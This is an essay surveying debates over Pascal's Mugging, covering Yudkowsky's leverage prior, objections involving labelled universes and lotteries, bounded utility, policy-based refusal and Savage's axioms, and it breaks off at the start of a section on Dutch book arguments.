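Yudkowsky had included the cat response, along with the leverage and complexity penalties, in his proposal for a prior that an AI might use, but he admitted that it was "formally a tad underspecified". A reader asked whether "tad" was a figure of speech or whether he had worked out the details and didn't want to publish them. The reader thought this was the hard part, and couldn't judge the proposal without knowing how a super-update works.

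Yudkowsky admitted that revising the prior was a figure of speech. He said the idea was "very underspecified", but so was nearly everything then known about how reasoners with limited computing power should handle uncertainty about logic. He hadn't meant it to be the main point of the post, and he wasn't sure that an AI would need it at all. He suspected that it partly explained some inconsistent judgments he had once made about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

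Formal theories of belief change have since specified more precisely when an agent may depart from Bayes' theorem. In 2013 Yudkowsky could only describe how he expected to behave. He first called the choice of a prior for an AI a "semi-open" problem, but changed this to "wide-open" after another reader objected that even a correct answer would need far stronger arguments before anyone could safely build it into a machine.

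## Criticism that the leverage prior cannot be so low

Yudkowsky said he would give up his prior only after seeing a portal. Several readers of *Pascal's Muggle* thought nobody should hold a prior as low as one in a googolplex to begin with, because the assumptions behind it are much less certain than that.

Others saw nothing strange in the prior. One asked readers to suppose there is a seven in a billion chance that aliens will land next year and declare a random human Overlord of Earth. Your own chance of becoming Overlord is that number divided by the roughly seven billion people the aliens could choose, which is about one in 10^18. On this view, the leverage penalty is the same division. If the mugger is telling the truth, a googolplex people could have been in your place, so you divide by a googolplex.

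The division works in the alien case because the aliens choose at random from all humans. The critics looked for worlds with vast stakes where no one is chosen this way.

### A universe of labelled people

The most damaging case was the one in which vast numbers of simulated people see a floating label and you don't. The reader who proposed it combined four assumptions, each of which blocks a defence of the penalty:

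- The universe is too small to contain huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, so people who have your experiences by accident don't outnumber you.
- People can build hypercomputers, hypothetical machines that exceed the limits of any ordinary computer. The size of the universe therefore doesn't limit how many lives they can run.
- People use these machines to create any number of happy animals, or humanlike beings whose surroundings are clearly different from yours.
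- These lives are no less real or valuable for being so numerous. This rules out Yudkowsky's multiverse, in which the inhabitants of each universe share a fixed amount of reality.

The reader thought this combination very improbable, "but not cosmically so". If each assumption has one chance in 100,000 given the others, the probability that all four hold is 10^−20. That is far below any probability we normally consider, but it doesn't shrink as the number of simulated people grows.

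Yudkowsky had accepted that the missing label cancels the leverage penalty, which gives almost every action an enormous expected payoff. Buying lunch might change the chance that someone eventually builds a hypercomputer by one part in 10^30. With N simulated lives at stake, lunch then affects N × 10^−50 lives in expectation, even without a mugger. You still don't learn which lunch to buy, because every alternative has an enormous payoff too.

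Yudkowsky was troubled that a finite set of axioms could give you unboundedly strong evidence about your exact situation. He felt this ought to violate Hanson's principle but couldn't say how.

### Does the missing label count against the universe?

He did suggest a possible solution, which is that the missing label may also be evidence that you don't live in a universe where nearly everyone has one.

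To see what difference this makes, suppose the hypercomputer universe has N people inside the computers and ten billion outside, who share the influence over the others equally. Its only rival is an ordinary universe of ten billion people without labels. If you are a random draw from everyone in whichever universe is real, your chance of having no label is about 10^10/N in the hypercomputer universe and 1 in the ordinary one. Noticing that you have none therefore reduces the probability of the hypercomputer universe from 10^−20 to

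10^−20 × 10^10/N = 10^−10/N.

Your share of the influence there is N/10^10 lives, so you can expect to affect 10^−20 lives. The N cancels, so the leverage penalty still applies.

If the missing label instead tells you only where you are within the hypercomputer universe, not whether that universe is real, the universe's probability stays at 10^−20 and you can expect to affect N × 10^−30 lives. Yudkowsky's original answer, in which one vast update cancels the penalty, fits only this calculation. He may have conceded too much, because anyone who accepts the random draw behind Hanson's penalty should also treat the missing label as evidence against that universe being real.

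But he noticed that his solution seems to bring back the Doomsday Argument. If having no label is evidence against a universe full of labelled people, then being born early is evidence against a long human future. Many people reject that conclusion because they don't think of themselves as random draws from everyone who will ever live, but then they can't rely on the same assumption to dismiss the mugger.

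### How sure can you be of the penalty?

In the comments on *Pascal's Muggle*, the reader was surprised that the problem was new to Yudkowsky, since Michael Vassar had raised it in 2007 under the original mugging post. Vassar had described worlds that have huge payoffs but don't contain a correspondingly huge number of people with your observations. Wei Dai and Rolf Nelson had discussed the problem further in the same thread.

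The reader drew from it the general lesson that if an argument gives you almost infinite certainty under some assumptions, you should ask whether you are almost infinitely certain of those assumptions. The reader had explained this to Steven Kaas when he asked for comments on drafts of his reply to Karnofsky, and connected it with *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on risks with low probabilities and high stakes.

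Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg start from a basic rule of probability. Let X be an event and A the statement that your argument about X is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a physicist argues that the chance of a disaster at a particle collider is one in a billion. If one such argument in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is also one in a thousand, the flawed cases contribute one in a million to the total. That is a thousand times the physicist's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the physicist has made a mistake.

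The same rule makes a prior of one in a googolplex very hard to defend. Let A be the statement that Hanson's argument is sound, and suppose you are 99.9999% sure of it. If it is unsound, you fall back on the complexity penalty, which gives a story of 400 bits a probability of about 10^−120. The total is then at least

10^−6 × 10^−120 = 10^−126.

The leverage penalty adds almost nothing to this total. If the mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, the expected number saved is about 10^(10^100 − 126), so you should pay at once.

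In his second dialogue, Yudkowsky tells the stranger that allowing for error everywhere would push his total probability above 1. That answer doesn't work here, because if two priors each total at most 1, a mixture that gives one a weight of 0.999999 and the other 0.000001 also totals at most 1.

Hanson's penalty depends on the random draw, which philosophers still dispute, so it is open to doubt even if, as a defender might say, his count is mathematics and leaves no room for doubt. It's unclear whether even mathematics deserves so much confidence. One commenter said that, apart from claims covered by Hanson's penalty, nobody can put into words a hypothesis that deserves a probability as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. The commenter's examples of hypotheses that deserve a higher probability included "purple is falling upstairs" and the hypothesis that his socks are both white and not white.

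The mixture would at least let you learn from evidence. Starting from a prior of 10^−126, you need about 419 bits to reach even odds, and that amount hardly grows with the number of lives. No display in the sky could supply that many bits, because you might be hallucinating, but you no longer need a googol bits. The drawback is that you pay the mugger before he has shown you any evidence.

### Giving extra weight to crowded universes

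Hanson himself may not be able to use the simple form of the random draw consistently because, according to the same reader, he accepts the self-indication assumption, which makes a universe more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it who could be you. Its supporters like it partly because it cancels the Doomsday Argument. A long future makes it less likely that a given person is born early, but the assumption makes that future more probable because it contains more people, and the two effects balance exactly.

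They also balance in the hypercomputer example. That universe has N/10^10 times as many people as the ordinary one, so the assumption multiplies its odds by N/10^10. The missing label then multiplies them by 10^10/N. This returns the odds to 10^−20, with no leverage penalty, and the expected number of lives at stake is N × 10^−30.

This doesn't mean that Hanson has to pay the mugger. After you account for all your evidence, the assumption amounts to multiplying each universe's probability by the number of people in it who have exactly your observations. As the reader explained, the probability of a universe with 3↑↑↑3 copies of Hanson is multiplied by 3↑↑↑3. A universe in which he is the only one with his observations, and can affect 3↑↑↑↑3 people who see something else, gets no such increase.

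Universes full of copies of you can therefore outweigh the one where you have vast influence. Suppose you give a probability of 10^−30 to a universe with N people who share your exact experiences and have no unusual influence. Its weight is N × 10^−30, compared with 10^−20 for the hypercomputer universe. The odds that you are in the hypercomputer universe are then only 10^10 to N. This restores a penalty proportional to N, but the penalty now depends on how probable you think the universe of copies is, rather than following from a simple count of who controls whom.

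The copies may also change what your ordinary choices are worth. The reader mentioned Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects you to take that box alone. People who take one box treat their choice as connected with the prediction, and they might also treat it as connected with their copies' choices. If you give five dollars to a charity that saves a life for $1,000, then N copies of you do the same and together save N/200 lives, so an ordinary donation can be comparable in value to the mugger's offer.

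The self-indication assumption has its own serious problem when combined with a complexity prior. A universe with n copies of you gets a weight of about n × 2^−K(n), and the sum of these weights over all n is infinite, so they can't be turned into probabilities. Under the complexity penalty alone, the expected number of lives saved diverges in the same way, which makes expected utility meaningless but leaves the probabilities well defined.

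### Stakes that are not people

Hanson's argument depends on a symmetry between you and the people you might save, since you could have been one of them. A reader who disliked this feature proposed replacing the victims with paperclips. In this version, a stranger offers 3↑↑↑↑3 paperclips to Clippy, an artificial agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and is the only agent of its kind. Clippy could not have been one of the paperclips, so Hanson's argument gives no reason to consider its influence over them improbable.

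Someone answered that Clippy should value the offer at 3↑↑↑↑3/P, where P is the total number of paperclips that might exist. This is never more than 1, since the offer can't involve more paperclips than exist. Clippy also thinks P is very unlikely to be so large, so it refuses. But this answer changes what Clippy wants. An agent that cares about its share of all paperclips has a bounded utility and was never vulnerable to the mugging.

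Yudkowsky's version of the penalty for causal nodes covers paperclips, because making and keeping them takes a great many events. Another reader thought a penalty like this should simply divide a hypothesis's prior by the number of bits your actions would flip. That would be more precise than counting people, but harder to justify. You can imagine having been one of the people in the stranger's simulation, but it is much less clear why you should regard yourself as a random draw from a collection made up mostly of events inside paperclips. Even the reader who had defended the penalty with the story of the Overlord wasn't sure that his argument extended to causal nodes.

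A single long life raises the same difficulty. One reader described an apparently ordinary person who goes on television, claims to represent the "Dark Lords of the Matrix", and asks every viewer for five dollars. The person says that when the simulation ends in a few months, those who paid will get an enormous number of years of happiness and the rest will get as many years of pain.

The reader estimated the probability of this by multiplying the chance that we live in a simulation, the chance that its owners would make such a strange request, and the chance that this particular request comes from them. If these are 10^−3, 10^−6 and 10^−9, the product is 10^−18. None of the three factors falls as the number of years rises, so a threat of 10^30 years of pain still amounts to 10^12 expected years.

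Yudkowsky replied that every moment of a life needs its own causal nodes. This adds the missing factor only if you were equally likely to find yourself at any moment of that life. The reader had avoided the number 3↑↑↑3 in case physics makes a simulation that long impossible, but doubted that anyone could be certain, to one part in 3↑↑↑3, that no trick could provide unlimited computing power.

A different reply concerned the man who threatens to imprison you in a spaceship for 3↑↑↑3 years. One reader observed that the ship could last that long only if its chance of failing in any year were about 1/3↑↑↑3. The man would also need to know the relevant constants of physics with similar precision to predict that the universe will survive. No amount of testing could establish either claim, so the reader gave each a prior of about 1/3↑↑↑3.

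This confuses how hard a claim is to prove with how likely it is to be true. Nobody has ever seen a proton decay, and protons may never decay. If so, their chance of decaying in a given year is exactly zero, which is below 1/3↑↑↑3. No experiment could measure the chance that precisely, but it would be absurd to conclude that the claim that protons never decay has a probability of only 1/3↑↑↑3. Similarly, the man is very unlikely to know that his ship will last, but he could be right by luck.

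### The lottery winner

One reader suggested that the leverage penalty is a complexity penalty on your location. Picking out one person among N takes about log₂ N bits, and a penalty of that many bits multiplies the prior by 1/N. Another reader disagreed, using a lottery to explain why.

Catherine lives on a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people and has won its lottery. An official asks for her identity card. But one person in every 3↑↑3 is dressed as a lottery official that day and stealing people's cards as a prank, so Catherine keeps her card and never gets her prize.

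Consider a case with smaller numbers, a planet of a trillion people where one in a million is a prankster who pretends to be an official. There are then a million false officials and one real one. If each approaches one person, someone claiming to be an official is genuine about one time in a million, so handing over the card is worthwhile only if the prize is at least a million times as valuable as the card. The reader concluded that Catherine, like the people standing next to her, has to consider only the ratio of genuine officials to pranksters, with no added penalty for being one person among a trillion.

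This ratio is another form of the limit from the Muggle objection. With N people and a false-appearance probability of ε, there are N × ε false offers for each genuine one, so the odds that an offer is genuine are 1/(N × ε). But in the lottery, N is the number of people who might receive a false offer, which can differ from the number of people at stake.

The reader saw that a clever mugger could use the difference by promising to create 3↑↑↑3 new people, or to give a small population 3↑↑↑3 years of satisfaction. If ten billion people exist and one in a billion hallucinates a portal, only ten people see a false one. The odds that yours is genuine could then be as high as one to ten, however many people the mugger offers to create.

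A defender of the penalty can count the people who haven't been created yet, but they will exist only if you pay. If you are determined to refuse, it isn't improbable that you are one of the few people who ever live. The stranger's honesty then carries no leverage penalty, so paying looks like an excellent idea. Once you decide to pay, you become one person among 3↑↑↑3, and his honesty becomes almost impossible. Whether he is telling the truth shouldn't depend on your plans.

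### Influence in a long series

A reader invented a Matrix Lord who runs simulations one after another and offers to keep dust out of people's eyes in the next googolplex of them. This scenario relies on a different gap in Hanson's count. The reader argued that you lose by refusing as long as worlds like the Matrix Lord's have a total probability above one in a googolplex. If their probability is 10^−100 and one inhabitant in a billion receives the offer, paying prevents an expected 10^(10^100 − 109) specks of dust.

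Ordinary descent has the same structure. In a hypothetical family line of a million generations with one person in each, anyone can end the line by having no child, so everyone in the first half decides whether at least 500,000 later people will exist. Hanson's limit of 100/N would allow only one person in 5,000 to have that much influence, but half the people in this line do.

The limit is mathematically correct, but it applies only when at most ten decisions determine any one person's fate. The existence of the last person in the line depends on almost a million decisions.

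The Doomsday Argument can restore the penalty in the family line case. If you know you belong to one of the first hundred generations, your position would be improbable in a line of a million, so your evidence counts against a line that long. The argument can't restore the penalty in the dust speck case, because the people in the simulations don't know which run they are in and their experience is typical of their world.

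### Exploitable or deaf

One reader thought these problems began with letting the size of the payoff influence the probability. People often say that the utility function isn't "up for grabs", meaning that you shouldn't change what you value to make a calculation come out well. The reader replied that probabilities are even less up for grabs, because they are supposed to describe the world rather than express your preferences. Yudkowsky partly invited this criticism in his second dialogue, where he tells the stranger that he must assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 or less because otherwise his expected utilities won't converge. Hanson's count gives an independent reason for such a low probability, but only if its assumptions hold.

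Another reader called the penalty a "prior ex machina" and turned the Muggle's own argument against it. The Muggle says that no human being can receive enough evidence to escape from a prior of one in a googolplex. The reader answered that no human being can receive enough evidence to arrive at such a number either. Everything you know about physics and how causes are connected comes from a single lifetime of sensory data. You may be very sure that you can't affect a googolplex people, but no surer than that data allows.

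Taken literally, this objection fails because a prior is what you have before any evidence. The reader's argument works better against the premises of Hanson's count. It is an empirical question whether ten decisions settle a person's fate or influence runs through a long series. On Yudkowsky's assumptions about the senses, a lifetime of evidence can reduce your doubt about the answer by a factor of at most about 10^(3.8 × 10^16). If you multiply the doubt that remains by a googolplex, the expected value still favors paying the mugger.

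The trouble also arises without Hanson's reasoning. Let p(N) be any prior for the claim that five dollars will save N lives, and consider how N × p(N), the expected number of lives saved, changes as N grows.

If this product can rise without limit, a stranger with no evidence can exploit the prior just by naming a number large enough that you should pay him.

If N × p(N) never exceeds some ceiling C, then p(N) is at most C/N, and the Muggle objection applies again. Whatever the evidence, your odds end up at about C/(N × ε) at best, so no evidence can make a large enough promise credible.

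The complexity prior is exploitable, and the leverage prior resists even overwhelming evidence. Mixing them doesn't help, because even a one-in-a-million share of the complexity prior makes the mixture exploitable. This dilemma assumes that ε can't fall indefinitely as the promise grows, an assumption the universe of labelled people was designed to avoid. It also assumes that saving twice as many people is always twice as good. If value has a ceiling instead, a prior can respond to evidence without guaranteeing that the stranger can win by naming a large enough number.

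## Proposals of 2017 that leave the prior alone

In December 2017 two contributors to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, proposed ways to refuse the stranger without relying on a prior of one in a googolplex. Alex Mennen argued that value has an upper limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, prompted partly by Mennen's post, argued that you should refuse as a matter of policy, because anyone who pays for unsupported claims will soon hear many more.

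### Is twice as many always twice as good?

Mennen argued against an assumption he called the Linear Utility Hypothesis, under which the value of a person's experiences doesn't depend on what else exists. If one inhabited planet is worth one unit more than an empty universe, n copies of it are worth n units more. Yudkowsky relies on this in *Pascal's Muggle* when he admits that refusing to pay commits him to a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3. That follows only if 3↑↑↑3 lives are worth about 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one.

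Mennen had some sympathy for the assumption in ordinary choices. If you would pay a certain amount to save 2,000 birds, you should probably pay ten times as much to save 20,000. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of birds in the world, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve looks straight. The stranger's offer covers too much of the curve for this reasoning to apply.

Mennen's main counterexample involves no tiny probabilities. Humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, or gamble on a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. If value is linear in the number of lives, the gamble has an expected value of 10^101 lives, ten times that of the safe option. Mennen thought almost everyone would call the gamble crazy.

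One commenter objected that extinction might be much worse than zero. That favours the safe option if extinction is as bad as 10^101 lives are good, but larger populations would favour gambling again. Another commenter was tentatively willing to gamble, and suspected that people refuse because they compare the exponents, 100 and 102, which look similar. Mennen knew about this bias but still couldn't accept a 90% chance of destroying everything when humanity had already done so well.

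He also asked whether you would rather live out your remaining n years normally, or live one more year and then repeat it n times, losing your memory of it each time. If a life is worth the sum of its years, repeating a better-than-average year is better, yet hardly anyone would choose it. The example is good evidence that people care how their experiences fit together, but it doesn't refute someone who adds up whole lives instead of years.

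### A bet on something else

Mennen also denied that people really have a leverage prior. Suppose that after opening the portal, the stranger adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unlikely statement X is also true. Later, somebody else offers you a bet on X.

If the probability of X started at one in a thousand and you now give the stranger a 1% chance of being honest, it rises to about 1.1%, and a bet on X at 200 to 1 looks attractive. With a leverage prior, the probability stays at one in a thousand and you turn the bet down. Mennen expected most people to think they had learned something about X. That may be right, but a Matrix Lord who is lying about the lives could still be hinting at something he knows, so a person with a leverage prior might take the bet too.

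Mennen argued that if you wouldn't have a leverage prior after seeing the portal, you don't have one now. The stranger makes the same argument from imaginary updates, for which Mennen's figures give a prior of at least 10^−15. Mennen also rejected Yudkowsky's comparison with a lemma, because thinking of a lemma is enough to change your estimate of a theorem's probability.

He added that an agent who reasons as Yudkowsky does is badly calibrated, because anyone who gives a claim a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 should almost never find good reason to raise it to 10^−15.

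Yudkowsky had also said that some probabilities must be extremely low because they must all add up to 1. Mennen answered that a human being can consider far fewer than 10^(10^26) mutually exclusive hypotheses, so their probabilities can add up to 1 without any of them falling below 10^−(10^26). He proposed that number as a floor for the probability of every claim about the world, a stricter version of Cromwell's rule. With linear values, this floor would make the mugging irresistible.

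### Worlds full of copies

Mennen then tried to show that even an ideal reasoner with linear values shouldn't use the leverage penalty. He relied on updateless decision theory, under which an agent should work out the policy with the best expected results before observing anything, and then follow it whatever it sees.

Suppose a world contains N copies of you, where N is 3↑↑↑3. A Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary man approaches one copy, offers no evidence, and kills all the others unless that copy pays five dollars. Nobody else experiences anything similar. All the copies follow the same policy, so his choice of copy doesn't matter, and no random draw introduces a factor of 1/N. A policy of paying saves about N lives in this world.

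A commenter pointed out that Mennen had left out swindlers. In a much more probable world, also with N copies, there are no Matrix Lords and one copy in ten billion meets an ordinary liar. Paying costs N × 10^−10 people five dollars each. If $1,000 saves a life, that money could have saved N × 5 × 10^−13 lives. Refusing is therefore better if the swindlers' world is more than two trillion times as probable as the Matrix Lord's. The size of N makes no difference, as with the leverage penalty.

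Mennen accepted the correction but argued in a sequel, *More on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, that further possibilities keep reversing the answer. There might be N² copies, N of whom meet genuine Matrix Lords who each control N others, which favours paying. A world of N² copies who meet only swindlers favours refusing again, until you consider N³ copies. He compared the calculation to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which has no sum but seems to equal 0 or 1 depending on how you group the terms.

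He therefore withdrew his earlier suggestion that linear values require you to pay the mugger. In his view, no coherent set of preferences fits linear values, so they don't imply any particular choice.

Hanson's penalty avoids the endless series by treating you as a random draw from whoever exists. Mennen replied that linear values don't fit this random draw. Suppose that one person or two people exist, with equal chances, and each person bets two dollars to win one that there are two people. Two people each win a dollar or one person loses two, so the total breaks even on average. Anyone who cares about the total should therefore bet as if the two-person world were twice as probable. This weighting is the self-indication assumption, which removes the simple leverage penalty.

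### A ceiling on value

Bounded utility makes all these sums converge. Mennen also thought that people's reaction to the mugger shows that their utility is bounded. By definition, an agent with unbounded utility will give up five dollars for any nonzero chance of controlling a sufficiently good outcome. Someone who would refuse at a given nonzero chance, no matter what the stranger promised, therefore doesn't have unbounded utility.

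He read Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying on a probability of 10^9/3↑↑↑3 as an unintended admission of this. That seems to read too much into the nervousness, because Yudkowsky's character does pay, and the disbelief may be what made Yudkowsky nervous.

A simple bounded function shows how the ceiling works. Let the value of saving n lives be

B × n/(n + B),

where B is the ceiling, here a billion lives. Saving a thousand lives is worth almost exactly a thousand. Saving a billion is worth 500 million, and saving a googolplex is worth just under a billion.

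Now choose some priors that don't depend on the number the stranger names. Let the chance that he is an honest Matrix Lord who will open a portal be 10^−12, the chance that he is a lying one be 10^−13, and the chance of a hallucination or trick that looks the same be 10^−9. If other charities save a life for $1,000, your five dollars is worth 0.005 lives elsewhere. He promises a googolplex lives:

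| What you have seen | Probability that he is honest | Value of the offer in lives | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only his word | 10^−12 | 0.001 | Refuse |
| The portal | 0.1% | 1 million | Pay |
| The portal and further checks | 83% | 833 million | Pay |

The last row assumes that only one hallucination or trick in 10,000 would survive the checks. Standard updating leads you to refuse a stranger who offers no evidence, pay him when the portal opens, and eventually believe him. If lying Matrix Lords were ten times as common as honest ones, the probability that he is honest would be about 9% after the checks, and you would still pay.

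The formula for value is the same as the one for the expected number of lives saved under the leverage penalty, with B in place of the likelihood ratio. But the limit now comes from what you want instead of from your beliefs, so your beliefs can follow the evidence and you can bet on them sensibly.

### What the ceiling costs

The ceiling has to be low. With the priors above, you would pay on the stranger's word alone if the ceiling B were more than five billion lives, which is fewer than the number of people now alive. A prior of 10^−30 would allow a ceiling of 5 × 10^27 lives, which is more comfortable but still tiny compared with the 10^80 centuries of life that Yudkowsky thought the future might hold.

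Someone may also sincerely care about every additional life equally. One commenter asked whether you would stop caring about people if you learned that the universe contained far more of them than you thought. Another argued that if a life matters less because other lives exist, you aren't valuing it for its own sake. Pointing out that people refuse the mugger doesn't easily answer this, because people also give too little weight to large numbers in cases where, on reflection, they wish they didn't.

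Mennen replied with an example about copies. Suppose Alice and Bob are both in danger, you can save only one, and you learn that a copy of Alice is already on her way to a distant planet. He thought this was a reason to save Bob, who would otherwise be gone completely. If he is right, the value of saving Alice does depend on what exists elsewhere.

The example supports limiting the value of duplicates, as a reader of *Pascal's Muggle* proposed in 2013. A human brain has roughly 10^10 neurons, so the number of possible brain states is vast but far smaller than 3↑↑↑3, and most of the people the stranger promises to save would be duplicates. This limit is less arbitrary than choosing a ceiling, but it stops only the largest promises. Even if each neuron had just two states, there would be about 10^(3 × 10^9) combinations, more than enough for a successful mugging.

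A different problem arises if the ceiling applies to all the lives that ever exist. Commenters discussed it as the Egyptology problem, because how much good you can still do seems to depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt. With the function above, a hundred billion earlier lives would reduce the value of saving one more by a factor of about 10,000. They would reduce the value of the stranger's promise by much less, so you would end up paying him on his word alone.

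Someone suggested a function whose returns diminish at a steady rate, and this does solve that part of the problem. If n lives are worth B × (1 − e^(−n/B)), earlier lives reduce the value of every choice by the same factor, so they don't change your decisions. But if B is one billion, you have to care e^100 times less about events in a universe that contains another hundred billion people.

Mennen considered a way to limit total value while still valuing everything in proportion. If every part of the universe has a share of some fixed total of reality, as in Yudkowsky's multiverse, value can be proportional to these shares. An agent that believes its own share is 10^−100 must also believe that it can affect at most 10^100 times as much as itself. A stranger who promises 3↑↑↑3 times as much is therefore also telling the agent that its share is far smaller than it thought, and the agent may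 find this too improbable to act on.

He didn't adopt this idea, because nobody knows whether such shares exist. If they are only a way to express preferences, he saw no reason to care more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another. A commenter replied that nobody can care equally about infinitely many places, so some weighting seems unavoidable.

### Savage's axioms

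A reader had proposed bounded utility in 2013 as a simpler remedy than a special prior, noting that the expected utilities in de Blanc's proof converge only if utility is bounded. A commenter on Mennen's post made a more fundamental argument, which starts from the reasons to think rational agents have utility functions at all.

The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The conditions also imply that its utility is bounded. If utility were unbounded, you could construct the St Petersburg game, a gamble with a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2 units, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the prizes are money, the casino's limited funds cap them, as *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* observes,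 but prizes of pure utility have no such limit unless utility is bounded.

If every prize is replaced with a slightly better one, the agent must prefer the improved gamble, because it is better whatever happens. But the commenter explained that Savage's conditions also require the agent to be indifferent between two gambles of this kind, which is a contradiction.

An older theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern permits unbounded utility, but guarantees the expected-utility rule only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. A contributor to *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?* pointed out that extending the theorem to infinitely many outcomes requires a bound again. The commenter on Mennen's post thought a utility function that fails in these cases was nearly useless, since almost any real action could have infinitely many results.

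Mennen had used this argument himself and knew the usual reply, that no evidence could ever leave you facing the troublesome gambles. Suppose the nth outcome has a value of 2^n and your prior for it is proportional to 1/3^n, so that the expected value is finite. The expected value would become infinite if the probabilities were proportional to 1/2^n instead, but reaching those would take evidence that favours the nth outcome by a factor proportional to (3/2)^n. These factors grow without limit, and evidence with a probability above zero cannot favour outcomes by unlimited factors. Because of replies like this, he preferred to argue from concrete choices.

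*Utility need not be bounded* rejects the argument from Savage for a different reason, tracing the bound to a defect in how his axioms treat infinite games. It proposes modified axioms that allow unbounded utility and that every agent satisfying Savage's axioms also satisfies. The new system gives the St Petersburg game a limited place but excludes a version with the sign of every other prize reversed. The paper compares this exclusion to the way some functions have no integral.

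This shows that consistency alone doesn't require bounded utility. It helps less with the mugging, because de Blanc's result implies that if we excluded gambles without a defined value, an agent with unbounded utility and a complexity prior would get no advice about any action it hasn't tried.

### Changing beliefs to suit a calculation

Some critics prefer bounded utility because it leaves beliefs alone. *Against Expected Utility* repeats the complaint from 2013 that probabilities are less "up for grabs" than values. It calls the probability function "sacred" and warns that other people could exploit distorted beliefs by offering bets on them. Values are subjective anyway, so changing them seems less objectionable. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* makes a similar point about priors that nearly rule out vast payoffs, arguing that we should form beliefs by looking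 at the world and only then decide what to do.

This objection is strong against a penalty that someone adopts only to avoid paying, but weaker against those of Hanson and Karnofsky, who had independent reasons for theirs. A bounded function is open to a similar complaint if the only justification for its ceiling is that it defeats muggers. Mennen could answer that he found the ceiling in people's choices, but that answer depends on what their refusal shows.

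### Refusing as a policy

Mowshowitz refuses the stranger's offer when it comes without evidence, though he thinks the probability that it is genuine is far above five in a googolplex. When the portal opens, he pays, though he still thinks he is probably dreaming, hypnotised or mad. He tells his readers that they would pay too.

The two cases differ in who gains from a lie. If you pay for a story without evidence, the man in front of you profits from inventing one, and so can anyone else who hears that you pay. Ten such visitors a day would cost you $18,250 a year, enough to save 18 lives through other charities. A man who can tear open the sky has put in more than five dollars' worth of effort and has easier ways to get money. He may still be lying, perhaps to win a bet with another Matrix Lord, but paying him doesn't attract imitators who can't do the same. Mowshowitz added that seeing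 the sky torn open is worth five dollars in itself.

He relied on functional decision theory, under which you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it has an effect, including in other people's predictions of you. For example, robbers carry guns because their victims pay people who carry guns, and they would carry bananas if that got them paid.

Under such a policy, you ignore the difference between 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 when you have only someone's word for the number. You can still care much more about 20,000 birds than about 2,000 if you can check the count. Mowshowitz suggested that people's usual indifference to large numbers evolved as protection against this kind of exploitation. A commenter doubted this because appeals for one child already raise more money than appeals for two.

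### Everyday costs against a googolplex

Another commenter objected that the costs of attracting swindlers are ordinary in size. Paying ten swindlers a day for fifty years would use up donations that could have saved about 900 lives. That loss outweighs the chance that one stranger would save a googolplex lives only if the probability is below about 900 in a googolplex. At any higher probability, you should pay every apparent swindler you meet in case one is honest. Mowshowitz's policy therefore seems to need the kind of prior it was meant to replace.

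One reader also doubted that the swindlers would come, noting that nobody attempts this fraud in real life and that a person willing to pay could stop after too many requests. But someone who really valued 3↑↑↑3 lives in proportion to their number wouldn't stop, and would look for more money to give away.

Mowshowitz first answered that he chooses his policy before anyone approaches him, when he expects almost nothing from honest Matrix Lords. He keeps to that policy until the portal opens, even though hearing the claim enormously raises his probability that it is true, and the portal raises it again. He admitted that this is inconsistent and, like Yudkowsky, blamed limited computing power. His answer has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because he can foresee how far a claim alone will raise his probability but ignores this when he chooses the policy.

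He also thought, conceding much of the objection, that Bayes' theorem often produces something like a leverage penalty without a special rule, since people who think they have vast influence are usually mistaken.

His remaining answer is that he may be deciding for people in other simulated worlds who reason as he does, in which case a bad policy would harm more than his own life. All of them could lose money to liars, though they can't all receive genuine offers to save a googolplex others. The habit of paying might even spread to the worlds the Matrix Lords come from, where people would then be too busy swindling each other to build the simulations.

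With losses on that scale, refusing can be the better policy however many lives the stranger promises. But Mennen's commenter made the same comparison, between one Matrix Lord and a world full of swindlers, and it has the same flaw here. There is always a larger possible world in which more of the offers are genuine, so with linear values and no leverage penalty, the best policy depends on how large a world you consider.

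## Formal theories of revising a prior, 2013 to 2026

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz both admitted to being inconsistent about the stranger, and both blamed limited computing power. A proper theory of belief change might justify the inconsistency rather than just excuse it. It would have to let you abandon a prior of one in a googolplex after seeing the portal, and preferably tell you what to believe instead. It would also have to explain why you shouldn't pay the stranger five dollars before he has opened anything. Several theories allow the change of mind, but they do much worse at the other two tasks. Of the writers below, only Abram Demski applied his own theory to the Muggle problem. The others were writing about statistics, logic or belief in general.

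### Why a planned departure loses money

The best-known argument for standard updating is that anyone who plans to update differently will accept a series of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. David Lewis wrote the argument out in 1972 as a course handout, *Why conditionalize?*, and Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission. In a 1997 introduction to the handout, Lewis recalled that he had thought the argument was well known but couldn't find it in print.

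Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that tomorrow morning will be cloudy, and a 60% chance of rain if it is. For some reason you also plan to lower your probability of rain to 40% if you see clouds, though standard updating would put it at 60%. Using the recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker sells you three bets tonight, each at a price you consider fair:

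| You win if there is | Price | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and then rain | $30 | $100 |
| No cloud | $30 | $60 |
| Cloud | $10 | $20 |

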